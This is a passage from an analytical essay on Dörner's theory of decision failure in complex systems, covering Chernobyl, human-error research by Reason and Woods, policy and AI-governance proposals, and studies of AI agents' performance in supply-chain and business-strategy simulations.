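The team won the prize for steady running, but the IAEA's advisers say the operators had little or no experience of controlling the reactor in the state it was in that night. The World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, an industry summary updated in 2026, blames a flawed design and inadequately trained staff. The operators could have been experts at their usual work but beginners at this task, much as students who practised on five simulations gained little control over a sixth.

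Designers and officials also made errors that Dörner catalogues. They did not properly follow up warnings from an accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 and from Ignalina in 1983. Salge therefore counts the planning and design of the reactor as a first stage of human failure and the operators' actions as a second. This preserves Dörner's conclusion but makes it less informative, because human failure in that sense lies behind almost every accident involving a machine.

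### Rasmussen's three levels and Reason's use of Dörner

Dörner had a documented influence on safety research, whatever the weaknesses of his account of Chernobyl. In June 1989 he gave a paper, also called *The Logic of Failure*, at a Royal Society meeting on human factors in hazardous situations. James Reason, a British psychologist and one of the best-known researchers on human error, admired Dörner's book. A page by the maintenance consultancy Assetivity quotes him as saying that it deals with mistakes "in a way that has no precedent".

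Reason had a place for Dörner's ideas in his own classification of errors, which he built on the work of the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. In 1983 Rasmussen distinguished three levels of performance. Dörner and Güss describe them as follows:

- **Skill-based** behaviour is practised and automatic, such as riding a bicycle. It goes wrong when the rider fails to adjust to a slippery road.
- **Rule-based** behaviour applies a known routine to a familiar kind of situation. A chess player who misreads the board may sacrifice a bishop because the move has often worked before.
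- **Knowledge-based** behaviour is for new situations with no ready rule. People have to form a picture of what is happening and make a plan, and they may lack the knowledge or mental capacity to do it.

Reason sorted errors by these levels. At the skill level, a person who pays too little attention may take off their shoes and socks when they meant to take off only their shoes. Too much attention can also cause errors, as when a pianist concentrates on playing a few notes softly and stumbles over a piece they know well. At the rule level, people apply a good rule in the wrong place or follow a bad rule. Dörner and Güss classify methodism as a good rule applied in the wrong place. As an example of a bad rule, they cite a study in which 40 per cent of students thought a ball shot out of a coiled tube would keep travelling in a curve.

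Reason used encysting as an example of a mistake at the knowledge level. Both encysting and thematic vagabonding went on to appear in safety teaching. Johnson, in *GEMS*, a slide for a course at the University of Glasgow, lists the two as knowledge-based failures and names Reason, Brehmer and Dörner. (GEMS stands for generic error-modelling system, Reason's name for his classification.)

Students on at least this safety course learned Dörner's terms, though the slide can't show whether any of them later used the terms to prevent an accident. The slide also omits Dörner's explanation of vagabonding and encysting, which was that people lose confidence in their own effectiveness. It says only that the person fails to recognise failure and does not face up to its consequences.

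### Latent failures

Reason is better known for the idea of latent failures, which shifts attention away from the individual. A latent failure is a weakness in design, management or rules that goes unnoticed until other events turn it into an accident. He compared such weaknesses to germs that a body carries before it falls ill. In his model, an organisation's poor decisions create bad working conditions, which make unsafe acts more likely, and an accident follows if the defences also fail.

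*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) illustrates the idea with an Eastern Air Lines flight from Miami to Nassau in May 1983. All three engines lost oil pressure in mid-flight. Two stopped, and the third failed at about the time the crew landed safely. The night before, mechanics had replaced a part in each engine without fitting the O-rings, the rubber seals that keep the oil in.

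The mechanics had always taken these parts from their foreman's cabinet, where someone else had already fitted the seals. That night the cabinet was empty, so they got the parts from the stockroom, which supplied them without seals, and installed them by feel in poor light. As they always did, they signed the step on the work card that called for new seals. They then ran the engines to check for leaks, but too briefly, and the card didn't specify how long to run them.

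Methodism describes the mechanics' behavior quite well, since they followed a routine after the conditions behind it had changed. But the label would not have helped the airline much. The airline had already had eight incidents with these parts, and the US aviation regulator had blamed individual mechanics rather than the maintenance procedures. Nobody had required the stockroom to supply the parts with seals or written down how long the leak test should last.

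Reason took a similar view of Chernobyl. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, he writes that the operators were in a "system double bind". Their task was beyond their experience, and they couldn't complete it without breaking rules. (He still counts the fall in power as an operator's slip, which the IAEA's advisers no longer did.)

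James Reason explains rule-breaking differently from Dörner. His example comes from British railway yards, where shunters were not allowed to stand between wagons while an engine pushed them together. Sometimes the coupling was too short to connect unless the buffers were squeezed, so a shunter had to break the rule to do the job. Reason argues that organisations tend to forbid another action after each accident, even when the work still requires it.

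Some evidence in the same chapter supports Dörner. In a study of 182 operators on a North Sea platform, four factors accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in rule-breaking. One was a feeling of superiority and skill based on experience, which fits his picture of the overconfident expert. But another was the operators' own estimate of how likely they were to do things like break rules, so part of the 64 per cent is close to circular.

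### Error as the start of an investigation

David Woods, Richard Cook and their colleagues think an investigation should start, and never end, with the discovery that somebody made an error. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook give an early example from 1796, when the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne dismissed his assistant because the assistant's observations didn't match his own. Another astronomer, Friedrich Bessel, later studied the case and found systematic reasons why such observations were imprecise, which Maskelyne had missed because he looked no further than his assistant.

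Woods and colleagues advise investigators to work out why an action made sense to the people involved, given what they knew, what was competing for their attention and which goals they had to balance. They also ask investigators to state what standard an action failed to meet. That standard could be written rules, though real work often departs from them, or what similar practitioners would have done in the same position. Chernobyl shows why investigators should state the standard, because in 1986 the IAEA's advisers judged the operators partly by a rule that did not exist.

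Both requests are meant to counter hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a decision as obviously wrong once its bad outcome is known. People who know how an accident ended overestimate what the operators could have known and underestimate how many other possibilities they faced. Dörner and Güss begin their paper with figures attributing 70 per cent of aircraft accidents and 80 per cent of shipping accidents to human error. Woods and colleagues would give such figures little weight, since they write that an organisation that always treats human error as the root cause "can be relied on to generate a huge volume of error statistics".

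They also question how much of a disaster researchers can explain with biases found in the "momentary reasoning of college students" doing artificial tasks, especially if the researchers have not examined the disaster in detail. The remark is about research on biases in general and doesn't name Dörner. Elsewhere in the book they cite a 1983 paper of his with approval and use thematic vagabonding as an example of how problem solving breaks down.

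The criticism applies only partly to Dörner. His participants worked for hours on problems that kept changing, which is very different from momentary reasoning. But many of them were students, and his explanation of Chernobyl relied on other people's investigations, parts of which turned out to be wrong.

Woods and colleagues also explain vagabonding differently, as a sign that a situation demanded more attention than the people and their equipment could together supply. An investigator who follows Dörner would therefore train the operators to notice when they are losing control of the situation, while one who follows Woods would first examine the displays and the workload.

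Dörner and Güss agree that hindsight is a serious problem. They note that a sound decision can end badly, as when someone takes up jogging for their heart, steps in a hole and needs surgery. They respond that they compiled their list of 24 errors by recording mistakes in simulations as they happened.

This is a good answer for the laboratory, but it doesn't apply to their verdict on Chernobyl, which comes from the kind of backward-looking analysis they warn against. It also leaves open whether the person or the system was at fault. An observer who sees a participant jump from problem to problem can't tell whether the participant does this out of habit or because the simulation supplied too much information too late. To find out, researchers would have to give other participants the same task with quicker and clearer readings and count how many of the errors remained.

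## Public policy, technology assessment and the governing of AI

Several writers have offered policymakers Dörner's findings, or similar ideas, as a guide. Unlike accident investigators, who already know how the decisions they study turned out, policymakers have to decide without knowing the outcome.

### Six rules and a simulator for crises

Kovalenko and Sornette (2012), in *Dynamical Diagnosis and Solutions for Resilient Natural and Social Systems*, discuss how people, societies and financial systems can recover from shocks. The two researchers, from ETH Zurich, pass on six recommendations from Dörner's group, which had looked at its participants' bad habits and advised the opposite. A person managing a complex system should:

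- keep reflecting and asking questions as the project develops
- analyse the situation carefully before acting, and have many kinds of measure to choose from
- try to anticipate the effects of each action
- estimate negative feedbacks and unintended consequences
- change policies that are not working
- work out what the real goals are, and avoid getting too involved in pet projects

The advice about pet projects is a remedy for encysting, and the advice about changing policies is a remedy for ballistic action.

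Most of the evidence for the six rules comes from Dörner's own experiments. Executives did significantly better than students in his simulations, and his group credited this to "strategic flexibility", which people can learn from experience or from repeated simulations. Kovalenko and Sornette add that people who have lived through financial crashes and environmental crises are much better at preventing and limiting them, but they cite no studies. They also report no test of whether people who follow the rules make better decisions.

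Later research gives the rules less support. The small-business owners who ran a simulated chocolate company did only slightly better than students, and practice on five simulations did little to improve control of a sixth. Doing the opposite of an error is not always good advice either. In Lohhausen, the good mayors asked fewer but more detailed questions as time went on, so a mayor who simply kept asking questions would not have been doing what they did.

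In *Dragon-kings*, a paper on extreme events such as market crashes, Sornette and Ouillon (2012) say that Dörner's error patterns also fit the 2007 subprime crisis, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. One such error is concluding that all is well because there is no immediate harm. They name the disasters without examining the decisions behind them, so hindsight bias could easily explain why the patterns seem to fit.

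Both papers propose more detailed versions of Dörner's microworlds, in which officials could practise for crises as pilots practise for engine failure. Kovalenko and Sornette suggest assembling the scenarios from standard parts, like an electronic circuit. One such part would make organisation C fail when organisation A fails and condition B holds. Members of the public could contribute their own scenarios.

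The comparison with pilots is imperfect because nobody has a model of a financial crisis as reliable as a flight simulator. Engineers know how an aircraft responds to its controls and can check the simulator against real flights. Sornette and Ouillon complain that central banks were experimenting on billions of people with models that, until recently, left out the banking sector. A crisis simulator could have equally serious gaps, and officials who trained on it might become confident in the wrong response.

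### Mapping the feedback loops around Uber

Dörner's work also reached technology assessment, the study of what a new technology may do to society. In the bachelor's thesis *Vorstellung eines sozioinformatischen Analyseansatzes zur Technikfolgenabschätzung in Anlehnung an Vesters Sensitivitätsmodell*, Krafft (2015) uses Dörner's Tanaland experiment to argue that assessors should map feedback loops before they judge a technology. The mapping method comes from Frederic Vester, a German biochemist who drew on the Tanaland results for his own list of planning errors.

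Krafft admits that 12 participants are not a representative sample but considers the result too telling to leave out. He writes that every attempt to govern Tanaland ended in disaster, but one participant succeeded. He also accepts Dörner's conclusion that the causes of the Chernobyl accident were entirely psychological, although the IAEA's advisers had revised their account 23 years earlier.

The method begins with a list of quantities that matter to the people involved, such as the price per kilometre, Uber's share of local transport and the strictness of regulation. The assessor then draws arrows between them. A solid arrow means that two quantities move in the same direction, and a broken arrow means that they move in opposite directions. Arrows that lead back to their starting point form a loop. One of the loops around Uber runs as follows:

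larger market share → more pressure from taxi companies → stricter regulation → lower profits → smaller market share

Vester taught that a loop corrects itself if it contains both kinds of arrow and reinforces itself if all its arrows are of one kind. Krafft noticed that this is wrong, because two reversals cancel out. The correct rule is

effect of the loop = (−1)ⁿ

where n is the number of broken arrows. A result of −1 means that the loop counteracts a change, and +1 means that it amplifies it. The regulation loop has one broken arrow, from regulation to profits, so it holds Uber back. In another loop, Uber's growth reduces the taxi companies' market share, which increases Uber's share and makes it grow further. That loop has two broken arrows, so it reinforces itself even though it contains both kinds.

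The regulation loop matches what happened in Germany. An association of taxi companies sued, and in March 2015 a Frankfurt court banned UberPop, a service whose private drivers did not need a passenger-transport permit. Uber replaced it with a service that used licensed drivers. However, Krafft finished his thesis in June 2015, so his map explained the ban after the event.

Krafft's overall forecast for Uber is less convincing. He counted more than 50 feedback loops, most of them self-reinforcing, which under Vester's rules means Uber had a poor chance of survival. But a count treats every loop as equally strong, and a single court ruling was enough to stop UberPop. Vester's method also sets no date for its forecasts, so this one can never be proved wrong. Krafft concluded that only half of Vester's eight rules apply to systems that combine people and technology.

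The thesis shows that Dörner influenced at least one technology assessment, but the Tanaland experiment supports only part of the thesis's argument. It suggests that people overlook feedback loops but does not show that drawing them leads to better decisions. Krafft also drew his map without the discussion among the affected groups that Vester's method requires.

### Three proposals for governing AI

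Some recent work on AI governance starts from a similar view of complexity. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, treat AI as a complex system, one with many interacting parts whose joint behaviour is hard to infer from the parts alone. For example, software that predicts house prices can influence the prices people pay, which then feed into its next predictions. A flaw in one widely used model can also spread to every product built on it. They make three proposals:

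- **Early and scalable intervention.** Regulators should be able to act before harm has fully appeared, as governments do when they close borders early in a pandemic. Because human reviewers can't check every use of a popular system, some of the oversight may have to be automated.
- **Adaptable rules.** Regulators should keep gathering information and revise the rules in response. The EU's AI Act allows some of its provisions to change but does not specify what evidence should prompt a change. Kolt and colleagues think this vagueness can be useful, because nobody can list every contingency in advance.
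- **Lower thresholds for evidence.** Regulators should sometimes act on incomplete results. If testers who are deliberately trying to provoke dangerous behaviour find some halfway through their work, a regulator could tighten safety standards without waiting for the final report.

The drawback of an adaptable rule is that it can often be abolished quickly as well as improved. Their own list of frameworks that could change easily includes the 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

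*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) is more critical of existing law. Hugo Roger Paz, of the National University of Tucumán in Argentina, argues that sorting AI systems into risk categories invites companies to design around them. He imagines a regulator that requires bias audits for high-risk hiring software. Companies respond by splitting one system into several components, each below the legal threshold. Every component passes, but together they still discriminate. Small companies that can't afford to comply leave the market.

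Paz therefore wants regulators to treat each rule as provisional and to plan from the start how they would withdraw it. He wants them to test rules in simulations first, then measure the effects on discrimination and competition as well as how many companies comply. He writes that the pattern in his example occurs repeatedly, but he names no real case.

His second paper has some data behind it, though not about AI. Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, applies lessons from research on why engineering students at one Argentine university drop out. A teachers' strike, for instance, could turn a temporary delay into permanent withdrawal, because the rigid curriculum gave students no way to catch up. From this work he derives five principles:

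1. Separate what people knew at the time from what they learned later.
2. Map how the parts of a system connect, instead of only sorting them into categories.
3. Expect different kinds of company to respond differently to the same rule.
4. Identify what causes a harm, not just what tends to accompany it.
5. Simulate a policy before introducing it.

Paz also recommends expiry dates for regulations and agreed conditions that trigger a review. He acknowledges that the evidence comes from one university, that nobody has put the AI framework into practice, and that he developed both the student research and the argument for applying it to AI.

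Much of this is similar to Dörner's thinking. Paz's complaint about regulators who count compliant companies but not harms closely resembles his idea of ballistic action, and separating earlier from later knowledge guards against hindsight bias. But none of the three papers cites Dörner, so these parallels are not evidence of influence. Both of Paz's papers cite Donella Meadows and John Sterman, who wrote standard works on feedback and delay, and Kolt and colleagues draw on network science and Herbert Simon's work.

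Three papers are too few to show that AI governance as a whole ignores Dörner. Krafft's thesis does connect him with the regulation of an algorithm, since Uber's software sets fares based on supply and demand, but the thesis isn't about AI safety.

### When a regulator should act

An official who accepts all this advice still has to decide whether to approve a particular system. Thinking about side effects doesn't settle the decision, because caution has side effects too. Critics of the precautionary principle, under which a developer may have to prove that a product is safe before selling it, argue that following it would mean losing too many of the benefits of new technology.

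Kolt and colleagues reply that the costs of waiting and the costs of acting early often grow in different ways. When harm spreads from system to system, each delay multiplies it, whereas an extra safeguard usually adds a steady expense. Invented numbers make the argument easier to check. Suppose that a flaw has done 1 unit of damage so far, that the total doubles every month until a regulator steps in, and that a safeguard costs 5 units a month. If conclusive evidence is n months away and p is the probability that the danger is real, acting now is cheaper on average when

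p × (2ⁿ − 1) > 5n

| Months until the evidence is conclusive | Cost of the safeguard | Extra damage if the danger is real | Act now if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 7 | Never worthwhile |
| 6 | 30 | 63 | 48% |
| 10 | 50 | 1,023 | 5% |

If the damage grew by only 1 unit a month, waiting would be the better choice in every row. On this reply, regulators would therefore need to find out whether a harm multiplies and how long they would have to wait for proof. Kolt and colleagues advise them to look at how closely an AI system is connected to others, since a failure in an isolated system is less likely to spread.

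This is the best answer to the objection, but it assumes that regulators can recognise multiplying harm while it is still small. Dörner's water lily example shows how easily people miss it. The downsides of caution can also multiply. In Paz's example, the rules drive small companies out and strengthen the large ones, which may be hard to reverse. Kolt and colleagues say only that the downsides of early action are "often" additive, and leave the thresholds for particular cases to future research.

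### AI agents in the Beer Game

AI systems now manage simulated companies, so researchers can ask whether only people make the errors Dörner described. Much of the evidence comes from the Beer Game, a teaching exercise about 60 years old that was developed separately from his work.

Four players act as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory in a supply chain. Each week, every player decides how much beer to order from the next one up the chain, or, at the factory, how much to brew. Storing beer costs money, and so does failing to fill an order. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, the players can't talk to one another, and deliveries typically take two weeks. The players try to keep the chain's total cost as low as possible.

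Small changes in demand grow as they move up the chain. Suppose that customers have been buying 4 crates a week and that every player tries to have two weeks' worth of demand in stock or on order. Each player then follows a reasonable rule:

order = latest demand + 2 × change in demand

If customers buy 5 crates, the retailer orders 5 + 2 × 1 = 7. The wholesaler sees demand rise from 4 to 7 and orders 7 + 2 × 3 = 13. By the same rule, the distributor orders 31 and the factory brews 85. One extra crate has become 81. The next week customers buy 5 crates again, so the retailer orders only 5 and the wholesaler only 1, and the distributor needs nothing at all. This growth in the swings is the bullwhip effect. (In the real game, delays spread it over several weeks.)

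Early AI agents did poorly. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five models and found that most showed biases like those of human players. GPT-4.1 and a small version of Gemini 2.5 avoided the common human error of ordering too close to average demand when a different amount would be more profitable, but they still produced the bullwhip effect.

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, compared older and newer AI models with teams from 12 Georgia Tech classes, more than 100 students in all. GPT-4o mini, an older model, ran up supply chain costs roughly twice as high as the students'. Without special preparation, GPT-5 mini ran up costs 33 per cent lower than the students', and Qwen-3 4B 77 per cent lower. With better instructions, shared information and a spending limit, the best agents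 cut costs by up to 80 per cent. The students were not professional managers, but Long and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the two groups performed similarly.

The averages hide large differences between runs. Long and colleagues ran each model 30 times under the same conditions, without any special preparation:

| Model | Average cost | Most expensive run | Typical variation (standard deviation as a share of the average) |
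|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

The reported savings imply that the student teams' costs averaged between 5,900 and 6,900, so GPT-5 mini's worst run had higher costs than a typical student team. A company or regulator that tested the agent only once could be badly misled.

Asking Qwen-3 4B for each decision 10 or even 100 times and taking the most common answer did not make its decisions steadier. Long and colleagues conclude that the problem is poor decision rules rather than random noise. Examples include overreacting to unfilled orders and overlooking beer that is already on its way, as human players often do. A five-week history of demand improved GPT-4o mini's results, but more advanced models did better with only the current week's figure.

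A limit on spending did help, cutting GPT-5 mini's costs by 25 per cent. Further training that rewarded agents for lowering the cost of the whole chain made them more reliable still. Neither remedy relies on an agent considering side effects, because the limit blocks the most damaging orders and the training changes the goal the agent learns.

In a newer test, *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) had an agent play only the retailer for 25 rounds while fixed formulas ran the other three businesses. It compared nine ways of organising the agent's reasoning. With DeepSeek-V3, total costs ranged from 19,400 to 56,100. Having several copies of the model discuss each decision led to the lowest costs with DeepSeek-V3 but the highest with GPT-4.1. These figures don't compare AI with people, and both models are now old.

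### A battery company and its future

The newer models looked less capable in a business strategy simulation. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) had 34 models run Back Bay Battery, a simulated company that earns about 80 per cent of its revenue from an established technology and 20 per cent from a new one. Over eight rounds, the player divides the research budget between the two. The score combines total profit, total revenue and the new technology's revenue at the end. Allen and McDonald compared the models' results with those of 249 MBA students at a leading US business school.

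OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, and o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash also beat the students' average. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, which came out later in 2025, fell below it. They tended to make large profits from the established technology but invested too little in the new one. The results do not cover models released in 2026, so they can't show whether the weakness persists.

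From the outside, this looks like methodism, because the models kept backing the business that had worked so far. But that judgement depends partly on the scoring. A player who cared mainly about profit would make similar choices on purpose, and weighting the three results differently could change the ranking.

These studies show that some of the errors are not unique to people. This is a problem for Dörner and Güss, who consider motives and emotions the main cause. A simple ordering formula is enough to produce huge swings in the Beer Game, and a simple formula also produced them in the cold-store calculation. Dörner and Güss could still be right about people, because language models may have picked up human habits from the writing they learn from, and a student and an AI agent can place the same bad order for different reasons.
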